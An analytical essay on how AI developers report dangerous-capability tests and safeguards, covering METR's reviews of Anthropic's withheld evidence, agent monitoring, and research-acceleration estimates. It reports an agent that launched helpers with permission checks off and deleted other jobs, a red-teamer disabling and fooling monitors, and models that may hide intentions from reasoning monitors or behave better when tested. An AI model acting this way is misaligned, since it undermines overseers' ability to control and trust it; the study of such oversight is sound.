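A score needs something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed only that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

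Readers also need to know which version of the test the developer used. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When they ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format did not show this improvement, perhaps because both models were already close to the best score it allowed.

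Luck affects a score less when a test has more questions and runs. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. If a model gets half of the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Anthropic published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts that anyone can look up or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

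Readers also need to know the exact model version tested, the effort made to bring out its ability, and the threshold, which is the score that would have changed the developer's mind. The version matters because a model with its safeguards switched on may refuse questions it could answer, and so appear less capable than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Without a threshold, a developer can call almost any score reassuring.

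| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report (2025) | 16 April | 22 May | 27 June |
| Human scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Margins of error for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

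A report that combined the best practice from all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, so each company could have improved by copying the others. None of the three met the other seven criteria, which include a full account of how testers tried to bring out the model's ability and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before settling the scores, but they had also helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while running a poor test.

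### Whether the results support the conclusions

Even when developers describe a test fully, they still need to explain how the score supports their claim of safety. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly lacked this explanation. On three of four biology tests, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that the model was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why it thought o3 couldn't already do so. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests without explaining what most of them meant or which ones its decision depended on. It called one set of three cyberattack exercises a key indicator, but reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than its predecessor, which had already passed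 two of them.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. In a test of dangerous ability like this one, a model looks safer when it gets fewer attempts, whereas in the earlier calculations extra attempts gave a dangerous model more chances to look safe. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

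The companies have a partial defence. Anthropic noted in its own report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of fixing strict thresholds in advance. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought high thresholds were reasonable, because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, and a model can do well on them without being much use to a real attacker. That may be right, but readers can only assess the argument if the companies make it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies hadn't explained how they interpreted their results, which should have been easy to do.

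Within three months the companies had changed their position. Stein-Perlman's follow-up that August, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their best models might have dangerous abilities in biology. They based their claims of safety on measures to prevent misuse and theft of the model. Readers therefore now needed evidence of how well those safeguards worked, and the companies differed widely in how much they provided. Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI outlined their systems for blocking dangerous answers and gave decent evidence that these were hard to get round. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing on the subject. xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were, and its model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, though the company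 may have left that gap on purpose.

By 2026 the leading developers were trying harder to bring out what their models can do (elicitation). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company measures dangerous abilities with the model reasoning at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. OpenAI runs its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way. Each setting suits its purpose, but readers get less evidence about how safely the model behaves when it reasons at length. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for strong elicitation. Developers had improved their thresholds less, and the institute was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make them measurable.

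### Late, missing and partial reports

Developers sometimes publish a report after the public has started using the model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card in April, but the version that Reed and colleagues scored came out on 27 June. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. A late report can still inform later decisions, but people who used the model in the meantime did so without it.

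Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks, and Amazon said it had done a little adversarial testing of its Nova models, but Stein-Perlman found that neither had shared the results. The Future of Life Institute reported that, as of June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, which explains which risks a company tests for and what it will do about them. The institute also found no data from xAI on whether its models can automate AI research.

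OpenAI has sometimes relied on one report to cover several models. It released o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate system card. In its GPT-5 card that August, it said it had not repeated its safety tests on the "pro" setting, which uses more computing power, because it considered the standard version's results a strong proxy. Similarly, its August 2026 update refers readers to the original GPT-5.6 card for details of the safeguards. Reusing results is reasonable if the models are similar enough, and disclosing it lets readers judge whether they are. A developer that skips a test for this reason can say so in one sentence, so it has little excuse for leaving that out.

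A warning can also disappear between one report and the next. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests was "saturated", meaning models scored too well for the tests to rule anything out. Stein-Perlman points out that in its Claude 4 report, Anthropic said its models were below the threshold on the same tests but did not repeat the warning. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

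A longer report isn't necessarily more informative. Anthropic spent 30 pages of the Claude 4 card on alignment, but Stein-Perlman notes that by the company's own account, its safety conclusion did not rest on that evidence. It rested on tests of dangerous abilities, including the cyberattack exercises that Anthropic covered in one sentence. Extra pages can also make bad news harder to find, as the senders in the *Complex Disclosure* experiment discovered. Counting completed fields instead of pages doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising test records, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when it shows only that they filled in the form.

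### What a rival's report does to silence

When one company publishes a result, readers can learn something about its competitors. Suppose half of all developers have no result from a new test, and publishing one costs nothing. In Dye's model, readers then estimate that an AI system whose developer reports no result scores 0.41 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose a rival publishes its score with instructions that make the test easy to run. If the share of developers without a result falls to 10%, the estimate for those that still report nothing drops to 0.24, even though they have done nothing new.

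A developer's excuse for withholding results is also less convincing when its rivals publish theirs. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4, so a lack of results does not explain its silence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published biology scores that same spring, so Meta could hardly argue that a score alone would help attackers. The most likely remaining reason is that the results would have embarrassed the company. Evidence that the model was dangerous or that it was weak could have done so, which means Meta's silence is not clear evidence of danger. The silence also matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone can download Llama 4 and run the tests.

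Readers can learn about a developer that stays silent even if they don't know why it does. Once four companies have said that their best models might help someone make a biological weapon, readers can reasonably start by assuming that any equally capable model might too, and a developer that publishes nothing gives them no reason to change that assumption.

Comparing companies' reports doesn't help when they all leave out the same thing. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored included a sample question, so the omission doesn't make any one company look worse than the other two. If readers only compare companies with one another, the companies can all become more secretive without any of them standing out. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored lower than in 2024, and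 all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies' use of their own unreleased models is harder to compare, because there is no launch to prompt a report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose what such a model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of it. Because Anthropic has disclosed its unreleased Model 2, outsiders can ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI whether they have an equivalent. OpenAI's statement that neither of the updated GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement doesn't show whether it has one, because the statement covers only those two models. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal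 use before staff use a model widely.

Outside testers can provide a comparison that doesn't depend on each company's choices. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with OpenAI's agreement. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of harmless ones. The best performers refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Readers can make this comparison because SecureBio gave the same prompts to other companies' models. If a developer had published only its own refusal rate on its own prompts, readers wouldn't know whether 66% was good.

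### The reasons developers give

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of a longer internal document. It gives the same two reasons for leaving material out, and a third, that some analyses were preliminary.

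Reed and colleagues think fear of misuse may explain why no report included a sample biology question. They suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed. OpenAI published redacted questions in 2024, and releasing one question would do little to spoil the test for future models. If a developer can't safely publish an item even in part, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it show the details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. This meets the STREAM standard, so a developer can withhold unsafe details without lowering its score.

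Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model are valuable to competitors, but readers also need them to tell whether a low score means low ability. A company therefore has a plausible commercial reason to withhold the information that would reveal a weak test. Independent confirmation would help here too, because the outside body could check the methods without passing them on to rivals.

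The third reason applies only for a limited time. An analysis that was preliminary in May 2025 should have been finished or abandoned long before the end of 2026, and a reader can check whether its results appeared in a later report. If they never did, that reason no longer explains why they are missing.

Lack of time is a common explanation for thin reports, and McCaslin and colleagues describe teams testing models under intense pressure to meet commercial launch dates. But the developer usually sets the launch date, and it can add the missing material a few weeks later. STREAM asks companies to state how long they had to interpret the results before release. That would let readers tell a rushed assessment from a careful one and see whether the time allowed was shrinking from one model to the next.

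## What did reviewers find when they saw the withheld evidence?

In a few cases, an outside reviewer has read material that an AI developer withheld from the public and then reported publicly how much difference it made. Nearly all of these are METR's reviews of Anthropic. They are the closest AI equivalent to the FDA's records of antidepressant trials, which let researchers measure selective publication because they were fuller than the published results. In the AI reviews, however, the developer also put together the fuller set.

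### October 2025: small redactions and a wrong answer

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full and redacted versions of the report, in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful acts that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR also received a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

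The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could see which arguments had gaps. METR agreed that the redactions fit the two reasons Anthropic gave, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

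Only two of the withheld items mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, after allowing for better algorithms, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Without them, a reader could follow the argument about Opus 4 but had little basis for extending it to 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, and at METR's suggestion, Anthropic publicly stated what kind of information it had shared. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

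METR agreed that the risk was very low, so in this case the hidden passages supported the public conclusion. But METR also found a problem by asking questions. At the start of the review, it had sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalised the model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning for warning signs, and a model penalised for showing them may learn to stop showing them without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

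Even the unredacted draft did not include this, because Anthropic had not yet discovered it. The fourth break-in of 2026 was similar. Reading the unredacted file protects a reviewer against selective disclosure but not against the developer's mistakes, and METR caught this one only because it knew what to ask. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers.

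METR's main remaining doubt was whether Opus 4 might act on bad aims by habit, without reasoning about them in writing. The tests in the report might have missed this behavior, but METR considered it unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the others by then. The public therefore read a better report than the one Anthropic had written unaided.

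### March and May 2026: two reports on one model

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw material that included five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. The main disagreement was over whether the alignment assessment could detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. An outsider could have raised that objection without seeing the redacted passages. The extra access seems to have mattered less here than METR's expertise.

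Anthropic again changed its report during the review. METR assessed both the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

METR's May review, the harshest of the series, covered a different chapter, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion on other grounds.

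A reader of the public report had no such grounds. If METR was right, that reader would have held a true belief for poor reasons, and could not have known that better ones existed.

METR had no specific redactions to comment on in this chapter, yet the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. A reader who judged openness by counting redactions would have found nothing wrong. A visible redaction shows that something is missing, but when a report summarises private evidence without marking what it leaves out, the reader can't be sure that anything is missing.

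METR published two versions of this review as well. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of Anthropic's planned changes. METR recommends the original, which is sensible because it shows how strong the argument was when Anthropic first relied on it.

### How good is the monitoring?

Developers increasingly use AI agents for their own research, and they run software that monitors the agents and flags anything suspicious. Outsiders rarely see this software at work. Three of METR's projects have involved it.

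The earliest review was part of the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of four companies that METR published in May 2026. The report assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company outside its control, for the period from 16 February to 16 March. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). But the researcher had also taken notes and brainstormed, which a model would have to do in its written reasoning, and monitors reading that material would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

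Readers could think the monitoring nearly worthless if they heard only the first half of that result, or sound if they heard only METR's conclusion. Both halves are true, and METR's conclusion depends on models continuing to think in writing that the monitors can read. Training pressure on written reasoning, the subject of Anthropic's wrong answer in 2025, could undermine that.

In the second project, the review of 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, which was the narrowest access any of these reviewers had. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"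 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Weak monitoring makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader sees a 10% chance that a model sometimes attempts serious misbehaviour, then learns that the monitors have caught none. If the monitors would have caught such a model 80% of the time, a clean record is five times as likely from a well-behaved model, and the estimate falls to about 2%. If they would have caught it only 40% of the time, a clean record is 1.7 times as likely from a well-behaved model, and the estimate falls to about 6%. A few withheld examples showing that the monitors catch 40% rather than 80% could triple the reader's estimate of the danger, even if none involved a catastrophe,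 and the reader might still call both estimates "low".

The reviewers could think worse of the monitoring and still agree with the rating because their agreement rested on the limits of the models' abilities. Outsiders have some independent evidence about those limits, since they can test the models on sale. But this part of the argument is also weakening fastest. As models become more capable, a rating of "low" will have to rest on safeguards, training and monitoring, where the public knows least and where the withheld examples were unfavourable.

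Like Anthropic's system, the one OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents has gaps. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. Even if OpenAI didn't know about these weaknesses and so wasn't concealing them, people relying on its published reports would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

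### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Outsiders can compare a developer's public and private wording most closely on whether progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under Anthropic's safety policy, this happens when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more. The threshold is meant as an early warning, because AI that speeds up the making of better AI could leave people less time to notice problems.

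Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in its public August report, and at just under 2 but possibly higher in the private version. Zinner and Brinsa report that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, and Brinsa adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR wrote in the summary of its review that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

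These statements are compatible. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). Then there is a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high, which would lower the chance somewhat. So "quite possibly" and "probably not yet" were equally fair summaries of the private evidence. A reader who took "less than 2" to mean anything between 1 and 2 would have guessed 1.5 and seen no particular reason to worry about the threshold that summer.

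This measure, the speed at which the models improve, is different from the productivity gains that Anthropic and its staff have reported. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. The company had said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa argued in a post published by METR that, on standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. Brinsa recounts that staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

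METR made its own estimate of that speed in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. Outsiders can plot a trend only from public launches, so they miss any model that stays inside the company and date the others too late. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

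Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On their main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

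That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offered for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later improvement look larger. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change seem more likely than a single jump.

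METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but acknowledged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring had probably contributed most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to messier work. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

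News coverage omitted most of these qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It gave no range and did not mention well-specified tasks.

### The evidence that stayed hidden

Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence from the assessment, so METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The redacted evidence includes forecasts of how future models will score. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have started new arguments as well as settling some.

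The public benchmark analysis is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence readers can't see, and it acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra had objected in September to standards that rest on this kind of "opaque judgment". METR's own team was not unanimous, and although readers have good reason to think METR is careful and honest, they can't tell whether they would have interpreted the same evidence differently.

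Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. The documents Zinner compared show that the company's position changed within days.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | Just under 2, and possibly over it |
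| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 in October, with wide uncertainty |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, because the system card deals with a single model and the prospectus with the company's overall pace. Anthropic said it based the new determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows that. But forecasts were among the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment, so the public learned that the company had crossed its own warning threshold without seeing the evidence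 for it. In the prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, so the company itself had lacked some of the information that outsiders lacked.

A British House of Commons committee then asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted assessment or the omitted information, because the material was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. She did not offer to let the committee read the material in confidence.

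It is unclear which result Anthropic would have wanted to hide. Evidence of very fast progress would alarm legislators but might please investors, and the company was preparing in the same weeks to sell shares. As explained earlier, a redaction on commercial grounds is weak evidence of a large speed-up. That fits METR's conclusion but does not help in choosing between 1.5 and 2.5.

### Claude as a reviewer

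Anthropic also devoted about two pages of the August report to Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. A model can read a long internal document in full within minutes, and Anthropic can show Claude confidential material without exposing it to a competitor.

However, the reviewer has a severe conflict of interest. It is a Claude model assessing whether Claude models can be trusted. Anthropic trained it, and decides what it reads and whether to publish its answer. If the models did have hidden aims, one would expect them to give a favourable review.

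That bias can weaken praise as evidence without weakening criticism. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound reports and 30% of flawed ones. It is then 2.7 times as likely to approve a sound report as a flawed one, and 3.5 times as likely to criticise a flawed report as a sound one. If there is also an even chance that it approves a report regardless of quality, whether from training or self-interest, it approves 90% of sound reports and 65% of flawed ones, and the ratio for approval falls to 1.4. Criticism halves for both kinds of report, so its ratio stays at 3.5. A reader can therefore take Claude's objections about as seriously as those of an unbiased reviewer of the same skill, while giving its reassurances little weight. This holds only if Anthropic would have printed harsher objections too.

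### How often did it change the verdict?

Withheld material can also count in a developer's favour. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the company answered an assurance checklist like the one METR later sent Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The public did not see all the details of the checklist. METR also left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, but Lucas Sato, who commented on the evaluation for METR, said that no redaction had affected its conclusions. METR's redaction statement for the *Frontier Risk Report* was similar and covered four companies.

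The five reviews of Anthropic are more mixed.

| Review by METR | Anthropic's overall risk rating | What access to non-public material changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Accepted | Let METR extend the verdict to a second model, and exposed a wrong answer about training |
| March 2026, sabotage | Not the main point of dispute | Little that is visible in METR's main objection |
| May 2026, automated research | Accepted, but not on the strength of the report | Showed how much the report relied on evidence that readers lacked |
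| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Probably right | Made the monitoring look weaker |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | Accepted | Made it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold |

METR did not reject Anthropic's overall risk rating in any of the five reviews. In the November review, private evidence changed the answer to a narrower question that Anthropic's own policy treats as important. In the October 2025 and October 2026 reviews, METR became less confident in a particular safeguard or argument. This record suggests that omissions from Anthropic's reports hide a reason for doubt more often than a reason to reverse the conclusion.

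But it would take dramatic evidence to overturn a rating of "low" while everyone agrees that the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. The reviews would be a much stricter test if the ratings were numbers. Five cases also don't prove much. Even if they were independent and randomly chosen, finding no reversals in five would be compatible with a true reversal rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These cases are neither independent nor randomly chosen, since they come from one reviewer and one company, and several concern the same models.

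The company also chose to allow the review, which is itself a form of selective disclosure. Suppose half of all developers are withholding something that would reverse a reviewer's verdict. If 10% of those developers accept a review and 60% of the others do, reviewers will find a reversal in only 14% of the cases they see, while 69% of the developers that refuse will be withholding something that would cause one. These numbers are invented, but a developer with something serious to hide would surely be less willing to allow a review, and Anthropic accounts for most of the company reviews that METR has published recently. Anthropic also knew in each case that METR would compare the two versions, which is a strong reason not to leave a glaring gap between them. Companies that don't expect such a comparison lack that reason.

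However, Anthropic has more to redact than most of its rivals because it writes longer and more detailed risk reports. A company that has done little testing may have no damaging results in its files, and a reviewer who read all of them would find little. That would suggest the company knows too little about its own models, but it wouldn't show that the models are dangerous.

METR's reviews probably understate how much evidence outsiders don't see, even at Anthropic. Unlike the FDA when it reviews drug trials, METR had no complete record, and mostly saw what Anthropic had already written down or agreed to look up. Neither version of the report mentioned the 2025 training pressure until METR asked about it.

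## Do admissions, costly acts and a track record earn a developer belief?

Few readers will see what a developer withholds, so many judge its safety reports partly by how the company has behaved. A company that has admitted mistakes or given up money for safety seems more believable than one that hasn't, and sometimes it is.

An admission can be convincing even when nobody can check it, because developers rarely admit to problems they don't have. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of developers with sound monitoring publicly call it sound, and so do 70% of those with poor monitoring. The claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so it raises a reader's belief that the monitoring is sound from 50% to only 58%. Suppose also that 30% of developers with poor monitoring admit to serious gaps, as do 1% of those with sound monitoring, out of excessive caution. The admission has a likelihood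 ratio of 30, so a reader who started at 50% should now be 97% sure that the monitoring is poor.

An admission shows that a fault exists, but not how large it is. Grossman's advice to assume the poorest quality consistent with a seller's vague statement applies here too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the process that scores a model's answers during training had also been exposed to the model's written reasoning. It said this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats these figures as lower bounds. That seems right, because Anthropic also said it had found more such leaks after thinking almost all of them were gone.

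### What an admission can buy

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability, so that person benefits from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information. This holds even if their motives are bad, because they can exploit the reputation later, when more is at stake.

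Suppose a calculating developer finds a small fault and would lose 1 unit of public goodwill by admitting it. It thinks there is a 25% chance that it will later have a large fault to hide, and being trusted at that point would be worth 20 units. The admission has an expected benefit of 5 units, so the developer makes it. A candid developer would make it too, so the admission doesn't help readers tell the two apart. If the admission would lose 10 units, only the candid developer would make it. Readers should therefore compare how much an admission embarrasses the developer with how much the developer gains if people believe the claim it supports. A developer loses little by admitting a dozen small faults compared with what it gains if people believe that the risk of catastrophe is low.

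Teoh and Hwang showed in 1991 that a strong firm may disclose bad news, or withhold good news, to set itself apart from weaker ones. The strong firm can accept a temporary fall in its share price because it expects later news to reverse it, which a weak firm can't expect. This reasoning applies only if outsiders can see the later news, and AI safety produces little news of that kind.

### Frightening results that sell

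Some admissions do not hurt a developer with the audience it cares about. The August report disclosed the unreleased Model 2, and Axios mentioned both the rising risks and the stronger model in its headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

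The warnings may still be true. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own tests that Claude Mythos 5 would attack real targets on the internet. But investors can read "dangerously good at hacking" as a sign that the model is capable, so the statement is weaker evidence of candour than it looks.

Other faults Anthropic disclosed in the August report would not help sell its products, so disclosing them is better evidence that the company is willing to embarrass itself. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone.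 It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Acts that a careless company would not copy

Claims are easy to make, so readers often look for sacrifices instead. Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows when a sacrifice is informative. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement earns a worker an extra 1. If the employer requires 1.5, the education costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75. Only the more productive workers get it, so the employer can tell the groups apart even if the education teaches nothing useful. If the employer requires only 0.8, both groups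 get the education and the employer learns nothing.

An expensive act is therefore informative only if a careless developer would lose enough more from it than a careful one to choose differently. Both would lose the same revenue by delaying a model, but the careful one also values preventing harm. Suppose a delay costs $100 million, the careful developer values the prevented harm at $60 million, and either would gain $50 million in goodwill. The careful developer comes out $10 million ahead and delays, while the careless one would lose $50 million and doesn't. If goodwill rises to $120 million because customers and legislators have started to reward caution, both delay, so a sacrifice is weaker evidence of care when a reputation for safety is worth more.

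### Amodei's list and Calvin's

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the leak and listed nine complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 21 October with nine decisions he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both lists.

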